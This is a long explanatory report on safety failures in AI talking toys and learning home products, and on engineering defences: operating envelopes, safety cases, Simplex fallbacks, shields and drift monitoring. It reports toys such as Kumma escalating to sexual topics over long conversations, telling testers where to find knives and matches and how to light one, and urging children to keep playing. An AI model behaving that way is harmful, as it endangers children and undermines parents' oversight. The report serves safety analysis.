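Kumma's responses escalated during conversations. In one, the researcher started with a children's cartoon and ideas for an innocent date, then used the word "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed varieties and asked about the user's preferences. In conversations of up to an hour, it brought up sexual scenarios that nobody had mentioned. None of the toys could alert a parent when a conversation turned to a sensitive topic.

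Miko 3 had the crudest protection against this. It kept nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation had nothing to build on. When a researcher told it a favourite colour and immediately asked what the colour was, it replied that it did not know. Murray and colleagues noted that this might make Miko less engaging. A special chat mode let it remember for a few prompts at a time. Grok kept up longer conversations without the same failure, so length alone doesn't break a toy's safeguards.

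The test shows what Kumma could do, but gives much less evidence of how often it would do it. The same toy gives different answers to the same question, and Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample. The researchers also pressed harder in some of the longer conversations, so the effects of length and persistence are hard to separate. The toys differed in their models, safeguards and memory, which makes it hard to credit any one feature with the better results.

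The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Cross gave a more innocent example in The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. When the testers asked where to find a match, Kumma directed them to dating apps, and when they asked for an explanation, it described several, including one for people with fetishes.

The answers about dangerous objects did not depend on long use. Kumma told the testers where they were likely to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and Miko 3 did the same for matches and plastic bags. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers switched it from its default model, GPT-4o, to one from the French company Mistral. FoloToy let owners make that switch from a list on a web page, so a parent could change the bear's behaviour without installing new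 software on it.

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for breaking its rules, according to the December news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its products while it upgraded their safety software. The National (2025) reported that an internal safety audit had preceded the changes to the bear. Kumma was back on sale within about a month, and PIRG reported that it no longer taught children to light matches or explained kinks. This retest confirms that FoloToy fixed the known faults, but it is weaker evidence of how the bear will respond to other unexpected words.

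Outside testers found Kumma's fault. Parents could hardly have found it themselves, because FoloToy did not show them the bear's conversations with their children. How long bears had been behaving this way before November is unknown.

OpenAI does not offer its own chatbot to children under 13, but its models were already in toys for much younger children. The company said in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that its ban on endangering minors applied to every developer and that it monitored its services to enforce the ban. The same article identified the robot pet Loona as another toy that uses OpenAI's technology, so one change to OpenAI's models could affect several makers' toys at once.

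In 2026 the criticism widened from shocking individual answers to the effects of months of play. *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (Klein, 2026) reported on an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. The nonprofit advised keeping AI toys away from children under 5 and using "extreme caution" with those aged 6 to 13. It argued that the toys' designers set out to create emotional bonds, and that a companion who is always available and always agrees can make real relationships seem difficult. Some toys labelled for ages 13 and over were cuddly and appeared in advertisements with children aged 3 to 8.

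PIRG had seen signs of this too. When a tester said it was time to go, Miko 3 sometimes said it was sad or asked to come along, and Grok proposed another game. A tester can find that behaviour in an hour of conversation, but any effect on a child's friendships would take far longer to appear. PIRG published another report in March 2026, on how AI models that are not for children end up in toys. That spring, its president argued in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026) that AI companies cannot outsource child safety to other firms.

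### Long conversations with chatbots

Kumma's escalation fits OpenAI's acknowledgment three months earlier that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. The company published that statement after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It also acknowledged that the separate programs that screen and block content sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let them through.

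Murray and colleagues connect the weakening to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against AI companions, refers in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) to multiple deaths by suicide among users of these products. These are the gravest harms among the cases here, and their cause is the hardest to establish, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress.

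OpenAI's remedy was to keep changing the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the company's finding that a later version of GPT-5 responded appropriately in 91% of test conversations about suicide, up from 77%, and in 97% of those about emotional dependence, up from 50%. OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. These tests are deliberately hard, so the remaining few per cent is not the failure rate in everyday use. Still, the weakness had shrunk without disappearing, and in May 2026 OpenAI was still releasing updates for risks that emerge over time.

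The makers of other companion chatbots have scrutinised them less, at least in public. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five Character.AI chatbots that play therapists. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, and one tester saw them respond to mental health concerns with excessive flattery. Murray and colleagues, whose organisation had also tested such characters, recalled that safeguards there had weakened similarly over long conversations.

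### What injury figures can reveal

Official bodies have found much less to worry about. Consultants writing for OPSS searched the AI Incidents Monitor, a database of news reports run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It held 11,536 incidents and hazards, of which 167 came under consumer products. Only four of these concerned the UK, between December 2017 and June 2024. The category was also loose, including one story about AI-generated images of the most beautiful man and woman in Britain and another about bots that bought up scarce toys for resale. None involved the household products the consultants were studying, and they concluded that potential harms were still greater than actual ones.

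The monitor's period excludes Nest's recall, the cold thermostats and Tay, which all came before December 2017, and the flattering version of GPT-4o and the tests of Kumma, which came after June 2024. The monitor also used only reputable news outlets, with no reports from the public, courts or regulators. The consultants said that more harm might have occurred than it recorded, or less, since AI may also prevent accidents.

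*AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), the Office for Product Safety and Standards' July summary of the study, described growing evidence of non-physical harm from AI in consumer products but limited evidence of physical harm. The cases above fit this pattern. Apart from the deaths linked to chatbots, where the cause is disputed, none involves a documented physical injury.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counts only physical harm. In a speech at the Toy Fair trade show on 16 February 2026, published as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), Feldman said that the agency's injury and incident data contained no evidence to date that AI in toys had injured children. He also said that the CPSC does not regulate content and has no authority over psychological harm, or over physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics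 or operation" did not proximately cause.

If a talking toy bear explains to a child how to strike a match and the child gets burned a week later, a hospital would probably record a burn and a match. It would record the bear only if someone knew about the conversation and mentioned it. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the conversation was the proximate cause, since the child's own act came between it and the burn.

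A clean record proves little in such a case. Let I be the expected number of injuries in which a toy's AI played a part, and let c be the chance that the record of any one injury includes the AI's role. If the injuries are independent, the chance that no record includes it is about e^(−c × I), which falls below 5% only when c × I exceeds 3. An empty record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only more than about 3/c expected injuries. That is three if every record is complete, but 150 if only one in fifty includes the AI's role. Murray and colleagues estimate that American emergency rooms see at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and injuries among children each year, so 150 more would not stand out.

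Emergency figures also miss children who see a family doctor or nobody at all, and they can change for reasons unrelated to toys. Toy injuries treated in emergency rooms fell in 2020 and 2021, and many people attribute part of the fall to families avoiding hospitals during the pandemic. Contracts can also hide harm. Nest's terms in 2016 sent disputes to arbitration, and a lawyer at Public Citizen told the New York Times columnist that customers had to keep the terms of the arbitration confidential. The information gap is wider for chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists incident reporting and independent safety testing among the things that commercial chatbots lack.

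Injury figures work well for sudden physical harm that is common enough to count and easy to trace to a product. If an update to the learning heater raised the number of fires from two a year to twenty, and investigators recorded the make each time, somebody would notice. Injury figures are poor at showing slow changes, rare events, and harm done through conversation. They did not give the first warning in any of the cases here.

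### Which routes the cases took

| Case | How the unsafe behaviour arose | Who raised the alarm | How long it took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest Protect, 2014 | Present at sale | The maker | Seven weeks from last sale to recall | Update that switched the feature off |
| Nest thermostat, 2016 | Over-the-air update | Owners | Two weeks to appear, then weeks of fixes | More updates, and restarts by hand |
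| Tay, 2016 | Users' input, partly through a repeat command and perhaps partly through learning | The public | Under 24 hours | Withdrawal |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | New remote model, trained partly on users' ratings | Users and the maker | Five days | Return to the previous version |
| Kumma, 2025 | Long conversations; some answers unsafe from the start | Outside testers | Unknown before the test, then a day | Suspension, then new safeguards |
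| ChatGPT's safeguards, 2025 | Long conversations | Cases of people in crisis | Unknown | Repeated changes to the model, still under way |

Of these six cases, two came from updates and two mainly from long use. One product was unsafe from the start. Only Tay's problems might have come from learning, and an unknown share of those came from its repeat command. None is a clear case of a household product learning something dangerous by itself.

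That count can't show that learning is safer, since so few products on sale learn much in the home. The cases are also a skewed sample. A bad update affects thousands of homes in the same week, and their owners find each other on forums. But when the setting on a single bedroom heater creeps up to 27 °C, the heater still has the same software version as others of its model, and its owners may well believe they chose the setting.

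Complaints seldom show whether a product changed in use, either. The New York Times column also mentions a lawsuit over Fitbit wristbands, whose wearers alleged that the devices failed to record heart rates consistently and accurately. A wristband could fail this way on its first day, after an update, or as its sensor aged. To tell which, someone would need a record of how the same wristband performed when new.

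## What is a safe operating envelope, and can it be built into the product?

A record of how a product behaved when new can show that it has changed. To judge whether the change matters, someone also needs the product's safe operating envelope, which is the set of limits on its conditions of use, outputs and failure rates. Engineers call the conditions of use the operational design domain. In CPSC's 2021 forum slides, Deborah Prince of UL described this domain as an exhaustive list of the overlapping conditions a product might encounter, and asked what should happen when a product is outside it.

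### From hazards to limits

To derive an envelope, an engineer lists the hazards, finds the quantity that controls each one, and sets a limit on that quantity. A heater can overheat a room as well as start a fire. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters*, Lee (2019) searched the CPSC's incident records from 2008 to August 2018 and found that four small children and one adult had died of hyperthermia, a dangerously high body temperature, after a room heater that appeared to be working normally overheated the room. Emergency crews measured 35 °C in one child's bedroom and 36 °C in another.

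Lee, an electrical engineer at the agency, tested the portable heater from one of these incidents in a laboratory oven to simulate a small room. With the heater on full power and its thermostat at maximum, the air around it settled at about 43 °C and stayed there for two hours. Neither the thermostat nor the safety cut-off switched the heater off. The cut-off wasn't faulty, but it acted only when the air entering the heater reached 48 °C or more. UL 1278, the voluntary US standard for portable heaters, limits nearby surfaces to about 47 °C in normal use so that they don't catch fire. When Lee wrote, it set no limit on the room's temperature.

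Part of an envelope for the learning heater might look like this, with invented numbers for the room:

| Hazard | What controls it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Temperature of nearby surfaces, and whether the heater is upright | About 47 °C in normal use; power off if the heater tips over |
| Overheated sleeper | Room temperature, hours of exposure, and who is in the room | No more than 24 °C in a bedroom at night |
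| Cold room | Room temperature | No less than 16 °C while anyone is at home |

These limits depend on the conditions of use. Lee calculated that a 1,500-watt heater can take a bedroom of about 3 by 3 metres from 16 °C to 38 °C. A room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings, so this one loses roughly 1,500 ÷ 22, or 68 watts, for every degree:

room temperature = unheated temperature + heater power ÷ 68

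A 550-watt heater can't heat the same room much past 24 °C, whatever the model learns. But if the room would be at 20 °C without heating, that heater can take it to 28 °C. A cap on power therefore limits temperature only for rooms of a stated size and unheated temperature, so the envelope has to include both. Sensors also age and switches stick, so the envelope needs a tolerated failure rate, such as one failed cut-off a year for every million heaters.

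UL 1278 has gained more limits over the years. Since 2016, most heaters that could overheat dangerously have needed either a cut-off that a person has to reset by hand or a fuse-like link, according to a *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* to manufacturers from the testing company Intertek. Some had previously used a cut-off that switched itself back on. From December 2028, most movable heaters will also need a switch that turns them off when they tip over, according to Intertek's *SUN* (2025).

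CPSC's *UL STP 1278 Working Group on Hyperthermia and Portable Heaters Meeting* (2020) records a discussion of limiting the room temperature that self-regulating heaters could produce and adding an indicator to manual heaters for rooms above 30 °C. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024) lists the warnings, labels and removable sticker added in the 2022 revision. Neither that notice nor the 2025 one mentions a limit on room temperature. A heater that learns its owners' preferences is more likely to overheat a bedroom, the hazard the sticker addresses, than to set fire to it.

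### An envelope for a talking toy

Outside testers have listed many of a talking toy's hazards, from giving dangerous instructions to forming a bond that makes it hard for a child to stop playing. Setting limits on these hazards is harder, because speech has no physical unit.

The conditions of use are the easier part. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 toy report. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reported that two of them, both for children as young as three, at first responded as though to a child but lost that context over longer conversations and discussed sex explicitly. Under extended questioning, this took about 20 minutes with the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and 30 to 40 minutes with the GoLabs AI Panda. An envelope for either toy would need a maximum conversation length.

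The panda would need more than that because it has a long-term memory. It could pick up a conversation a month later, and it stayed in its degraded state after the testers turned it off and on again. A toy like this could bring what an adult or older sibling said to it into a conversation with a younger child. The panda's conditions of use therefore include everything said to it since someone last wiped its memory, but a test of a new panda covers only the first conversation.

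The model behind a toy also has conditions of use, which may not match the toy's. According to Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. PIRG signed up as a developer with several model makers and found that only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

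For outputs, somebody has to write a scale and score the toy's answers on it. A scale for matches might have three levels, depending on whether the toy sends the child to a grown-up, says where matches are, or explains how to strike one. In PIRG's 2026 tests, all seven toys gave information on where to find dangerous household items, and two explained step by step how to light a match, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*. Klein reported that Common Sense Media judged 27% of the responses of three toys unsuitable for children. These figures depend on which questions the testers ask and how strictly they score. A maker that wants a baseline has to keep the questions, the scale and the scorers the same, or it can't tell whether a different score comes from the toy or the test.

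People can't read every answer, so a maker would probably use a classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose a fleet of toys gives a million answers a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the maker used it to block answers, it would block about 10,000 harmless ones a day and still let ten harmful ones through.

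It is also a poor measuring instrument when harm is rare. If p is the true share of harmful answers, then

share flagged = 0.9 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

In this example, 1.009% of answers are flagged, and almost all of those are false alarms. If children started using new slang and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the flagged share would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, more than ten times what all the harmful answers contribute to it. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged answers, and some of the unflagged ones, to estimate the real rate of harmful answers.

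Because a toy's answers vary, its failure rate matters more than it would for most products. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* describes a producer at an Atlanta television station asking the Alilo bunny where the matches were. The toy refused to answer. Another time, it answered a similar question by naming a kitchen drawer near the stove, and offered to explain how matches work. If a toy answers a dangerous question one time in ten, a tester who asks ten times still has a 35% chance of seeing only refusals.

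No one has given toymakers such an envelope. In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch said there were very few rules about safety testing for AI toys, although some toys had better safeguards than a year earlier.

### The safety case and its indicators

A list of limits gives no reason to believe that a product will stay within them. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UL (2021) wrote that the usual approach of prescribing requirements was not practical for autonomous products. Its standard UL 4600, first issued in 2020, instead requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe within its operational design domain and over its whole life. A knowledgeable independent person must review the safety case.

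A safety case has three layers. For the learning heater, a small part of one might read:

- Claim: the heater never keeps a bedroom above 24 °C for more than an hour at night.
- Argument: the software ignores higher night-time settings, and a separate sensor cuts the power if the room gets too warm anyway.
- Evidence: tests in rooms of different sizes, including some with a badly placed sensor and a model that has learned to ask for 28 °C.

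UL 4600 also prompts manufacturers to consider what they may have missed. Its clause on machine learning, which Prince showed the forum, requires performance measures and an argument that the results are acceptable. It also warns of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse in real use.

The argument can still be wrong. For example, the tests may never have included a heater behind a sofa, where the sensor reads the air in the wrong place. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which link the safety case to data from use so that makers can detect protections that don't work as planned. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines an indicator more strictly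 as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs repair.

Suppose the heater's safety case allows ten overheated bedrooms in every million heater-nights. The measured rate together with that limit is a safety performance indicator. How often owners correct the heater is only a performance indicator, because it measures comfort. The heater that learned to keep a bedroom at 27 °C would score very well on it. Koopman's example from vehicles is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

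One bad event doesn't necessarily disprove a claim. Koopman describes a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres, where only the whole fleet's record can show whether an incident was within the budget or part of a trend. At the fire risk imagined earlier, two million heaters would cause about two fires a year. A third fire would be weak evidence that the risk was higher, but chance alone would produce eight or more in a year only about once in a thousand years. Koopman's indicators also include early warnings, such as the number of pedestrians that one of a car's sensors misses. The heater's maker could likewise count how often its two temperature sensors disagree, long before anyone gets hurt.

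Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, took this further for aircraft that taxi on their own. They linked the indicators to the risk model inside the safety case, so that measurements from operation could revise the risk estimate. An indicator can also catch problems that UL 4600's reassessment after a large change to the learning part would miss. For example, moving the heater to another room can make a claim false without changing the product.

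Most experience with safe operating envelopes comes from vehicles and aircraft, which send their makers a lot of data. At the CPSC forum, UL's Mahmood Tabaddor offered UL 4600 only as one possible model for consumer products.

### A simple controller behind the learning one

At the same forum, Dave Wilson of the Consumer Technology Association argued for built-in safety, and his argument implies that much of this work is unnecessary. If a gas valve closes whenever the pilot flame goes out, nobody needs to know what the controller has learned.

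The Simplex architecture is a general form of this idea. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other, according to a doctoral thesis by Crenshaw (2008), which traced it to the computer scientist Lui Sha's paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on systems where failure was dangerous and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). Adaptive products raise much the same problem because their behavior also changes while they are in use.

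A Simplex system has three parts:

1. A high-performance controller does the normal work, although nobody has shown it to be safe. In the heater, this is the model that sets the temperature.
2. A safe controller is simple enough to check thoroughly. It usually just stops the machine.
3. A monitor watches the state of the system and switches from the first controller to the safe one when it detects danger.

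Fighter aircraft have an automatic system that rolls them upright and pulls up when it detects that they are about to hit the ground. Engineers fixed this manoeuvre in advance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses it as an example of a safe controller.

Simplex works only if it switches from the learning controller to the safe one early enough. Nesti and colleagues used it with a pole balanced on a rotating arm. Once the pole leans too far, no controller can recover it, so they calculated the positions and speeds from which the safe controller still could, and kept the learning controller within that region. They also used Simplex on a small rover. The dangers a rover meets are too varied for such calculations, so they set a safety envelope for it. In both experiments, the fallback to the safe controller prevented faults caused by the learning component.

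The learning part must also be unable to interfere with the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the two in isolated sections of one chip, so that a fault in the neural network's software, or a cyberattack on it, couldn't spread to the safe controller. A limit in a heater's ordinary software has less protection, because the next over-the-air update might change it. An update can't change the thermal cut-out, because it is a piece of metal.

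A third condition is that the relevant state must be visible to the monitor, which otherwise cannot detect a violation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which recommends Simplex for machines that contain large AI models. If a car's perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its map of the street, every later step can be logically correct and still be wrong about the world. A home heater can fail in the same way. Lee tested a wall thermostat that cut off the heating, on average, about 33 °C above the temperature on its dial. Software that refuses to set such a thermostat above 24 °C hardly limits the temperature of the room.

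Researchers have relaxed some of the original requirements. Because proving that a fallback is safe can be difficult, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a version that checks safety while the system runs, so even a faulty fallback can't make the system unsafe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapted the design for controllers that learn. After a switch, the original version leaves the safe controller in charge permanently, but theirs can hand control back to the learning controller, which it also retrains to be safer. They tried it on a rover and on a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin.

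Retraining matters because a model can keep learning settings above a cap while the cap hides them. Suppose a heater's software caps the night-time temperature at 24 °C, but its model goes on learning from a user who always asks for 28 °C. Under the gentle learning rule described earlier, the stored setting reaches 27.1 °C after 20 days, and nobody notices because the room never passes 24 °C. If an update then removes the cap by mistake, the heater can warm the bedroom by three degrees that night, and a maker that tracks only room temperature would have had no warning.

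### Shields and learning with guarantees

Simplex replaces the learning controller when there is danger, whereas a shield leaves it in charge and blocks individual unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other checks each action the controller chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both are designed to interfere as little as possible, so the controller can still learn anything that doesn't break a safety rule.

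The shield has to predict what each action will lead to, because a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. It needs a simplified model to do this. The model may be rough, but its errors must be on the cautious side.

An oil-filled heater shows why. It goes on giving off heat after it switches off, so the room keeps warming for a while. If the extra rise is 1 °C, a shield that enforces a limit of 24 °C has to stop the heating at 23 °C:

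switch-off temperature = limit − extra rise

The maker knows the extra rise only from measurements. Suppose it averages 1 °C in the homes the maker has tested but reaches 1.8 °C in a small, well-insulated nursery. A shield built on the average lets the nursery get to 24.8 °C. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) identified this weakness in existing shields, which typically assume that the designers know how the environment responds. In their experiments, a shield built on single best estimates could break its safety limit.

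Their own shield uses a range that contains the true value with a stated high confidence, and guards against the worst case in that range. For the heater, this would mean switching off at 22.2 °C, which leaves most homes a little cooler than necessary. As more data come in, the range narrows and the shield becomes less restrictive. The guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the data, so it no longer holds if the family moves the heater to a room unlike any that the maker measured.

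Other methods build the guarantee into the learning. Some use a Lyapunov function, a number that falls as the system settles down, a bit like stored energy. If every action lowers it, the system can't become unstable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these guarantees depend on a safe starting policy and on accurate estimates of how dangerous each situation is. Another approach uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. It needs sound starting assumptions and a known Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct in practice. It may be possible to construct one for a plain heater, but a teddy bear would require an equation for how a child responds to it, which nobody has.

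With any of these methods, the maker has less need to track what the model learns. The maker still has to check the assumptions about rooms and sensors, which can also become false after sale.

### Where built-in safety falls short

The first weakness in Wilson's argument is that products people already consider safe have safety gaps. The heaters in Lee's report had no AI and appeared to be working normally, but they had no limit on room temperature. A learning heater that only matched them would have no limit either. It would also be more likely to heat a bedroom at night, since it doesn't wait for anyone to turn a dial.

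Remote control removes a safety check that human operators provide without anyone noticing. Someone who turns on a heater by hand can see if a curtain is touching the grille. Someone using a phone can't, and neither can a model unless the product has a camera. A 2017 revision of UL 1278, which took effect in March 2019, added separate requirements for heaters that take wireless or remote commands, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018).

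CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) covers about 512,500 heaters sold in the US between September 2021 and September 2024. Tests found that they did not comply with UL 1278 and that their wireless control features posed a risk of overheating and fire. The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. Wilson could fairly answer that these heaters were never designed to be safe, but they were on sale for three years, so a built-in limit protects people only if someone checks that it is there.

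Tabaddor went further at the forum, objecting among other things that the user is part of the product. This hardly matters with a gas burner, because the valve closes the same way for every cook, but it matters a great deal with the AI Panda, because what one person says to the toy can shape what it later says to another.

Wilson's argument is stronger against Tabaddor's point about the missing worst case, because a fixed limit restores a worst case. If the cut-off works at 48 °C with the heater on full power, it doesn't matter which of the millions of possible schedules the model has learned.

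Some products are dangerous when they fail to act. A nursery heater is safe when it is off, but a smoke alarm that is off can't warn anyone of a fire. One solution is to let the learning part add alarms but never silence them, while a fixed rule sounds the alarm whenever smoke passes a set level, regardless of the model's output. Nest Protect's software, by contrast, let people silence the alarm with a wave.

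People want smart alarms partly because ordinary ones go off when someone makes toast, but an alarm with this rule can't learn to ignore toast. Owners who get tired of the noise may take the alarm down. A compromise would let the model delay a warning by half a minute in thin smoke, but never in thick smoke.

Tabaddor's slides list a smart fire alarm that failed to sound during a fire in 2014. If the entry refers to Nest Protect, it overstates what happened, because Nest recalled those alarms without any reported incidents.

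Heating can be dangerous when it stays off as well as when it stays on, as the Nest thermostats' shutdown in 2016 showed. A useful fallback would be a simple thermostat with its own power supply that turns the heating on when the temperature falls below 16 °C.

Speech is even harder to shield. A filter on a toy's answers is a kind of shield, but it lacks two things a shield needs. Nobody can write the rule "say nothing harmful to this child" as a measurable condition, and the classifier used in its place makes mistakes. The toy also has no model of what a child will do after hearing an answer.

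A safe fallback does exist. Old talking toys had a fixed set of lines that a person could read in an afternoon. KERO reported that parents can now switch off the chatbot in the Miko robot and keep its preloaded games and stories, which is in effect a manual Simplex switch. An automatic switch would need a monitor that reliably recognises when a conversation has gone wrong, which is the same classifier problem.

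Limits on single answers also miss harm that builds up slowly. Klein reported that AI toys may say they love a child, remember past conversations and ask about the child's daily life. A filter would pass each remark, and any harm would come from hearing such remarks every day for months.

### Which products fixed limits are enough for

A fixed limit can replace most tracking of the model if a sensor measures the hazard itself, the product can reach a safe state in time, and neither learning nor an update can remove the limit.

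| Product and hazard | Can a sensor measure it? | Safe fallback | Are fixed limits enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater: fire | Yes | Off | Yes |
| Heater: overheated bedroom | Yes, with a sensor that reads the room correctly | Off | Yes, if the maker builds one in |
| Thermostat: cold house | Yes | A simple heating rule with its own power | Yes, if the fallback works without the main software |
| Robot vacuum: falling down stairs | Mostly, though dust and dark floors can mislead it | Stop | Mostly, while the sensors are clean |
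| Smoke alarm: silence | Yes | Sound the alarm | Only if the model can't silence it |
| Talking toy or chatbot: dangerous answers | No | Scripted lines | No |
| Talking toy: attachment over months | No | Less time with the toy | No |

The heater's maker would still have to check the sensors as they age and review every update for changes to the limit, but that is much less work than tracking what two million heaters have learned.

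For a toy, the most helpful fixed limits are on its conditions of use. A 15-minute limit on each conversation, with the memory wiped afterward, would have ended the conversation before PIRG's testers saw the Alilo bunny's safeguards weaken. These measures probably wouldn't have stopped the same toy from telling a reporter where the matches were, since the reporter got that answer with little effort. The maker has to keep counting such failures to find out how often they happen.

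## How can a gradual change be detected in data from products in use?

The number of dangerous answers a toy gives, or of nights when a heater overheats, goes up and down by chance even when nothing has changed. A monitor is a rule for deciding when the latest numbers differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. Some monitors compare the product's current inputs with earlier ones, and others count its errors. Either kind can give false alarms if people check it every day, because most statistical tests are designed for a single check.

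### Comparing inputs with the baseline

The simplest monitors compare how often each input value occurs now with how often it occurred in the baseline. They need no information about whether the product behaved well.

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble earlier ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind. The user sorts the inputs into bands and adds up, over all bands,

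(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the learning heater records the room temperature whenever it switches on, and the family moves it to a draughtier room.

| Room temperature at switch-on | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16 °C | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| 16–20 °C | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
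| Above 20 °C | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |

The total is 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The heater's change therefore counts as small, although the heater now starts in a cold room twice as often.

The rule of thumb uses the same limits for any number of readings. With ten bands, a large baseline and only 50 current readings, an unchanged product has an average PSI of about 0.18 by chance. The review reports a proposal to take the limits from statistical theory instead. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period but not in the other, so a heater's first reading below freezing could trigger an alarm.

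The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. If F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, the test measures the largest gap between the two periods:

D = largest value of |current F(x) − baseline F(x)|

In the table, 40% of current readings and 20% of baseline readings are below 16 °C, so D is at least 0.20. With a large baseline and n independent current readings, D exceeds about 1.36 ÷ √n by chance only one time in twenty. A gap of 0.20 is significant after about 47 readings. After a million readings, a gap of 0.0014 is also significant, though nobody in the house would feel it. These thresholds don't apply to 47 readings from one cold weekend, because those readings are not independent.

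PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both treat each kind of input separately, so they can miss a change in how inputs are combined. For example, a household that used to ask for a warm room in the evening and a cool one at night might start asking for the opposite. The heater still gets requests at the same hours and for the same temperatures, so both measures are zero for both hours and temperatures. But the room is now warm at night, which could overheat a sleeping child.

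A kernel test compares whole combinations. It uses a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they differ. The resulting distance between two sets of data has the name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, define it this way:

MMD² = average k within the baseline + average k within the current data − 2 × average k between the two

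If hours and temperatures take the values 0 and 1, and k = exp(−distance² ÷ 2), the average similarity in the household example is 0.684 within each period and 0.607 between the two periods. MMD² is then about 0.15, compared with 0 if nothing had changed.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tried five tests that examine several columns together on 137.5 million rows of data that feed the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They altered some of the data so that they knew where the changes were. When the alterations were strong, the best kernel test detected 80% of them, with a false alarm rate of 3%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm in every comparison, because columns of identification numbers differed between the samples whether or not anything had changed. Neither the kernel test nor its closest rival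 worked reliably when the alterations touched less than 0.6% of rows, and an unsafe change in a few homes among thousands could easily be that small.

A talking toy's inputs are sentences, which can't be compared column by column. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) had a similar problem with images. They got the best results by using an already trained classifier to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then comparing the lists. A toymaker could do the same with sentences.

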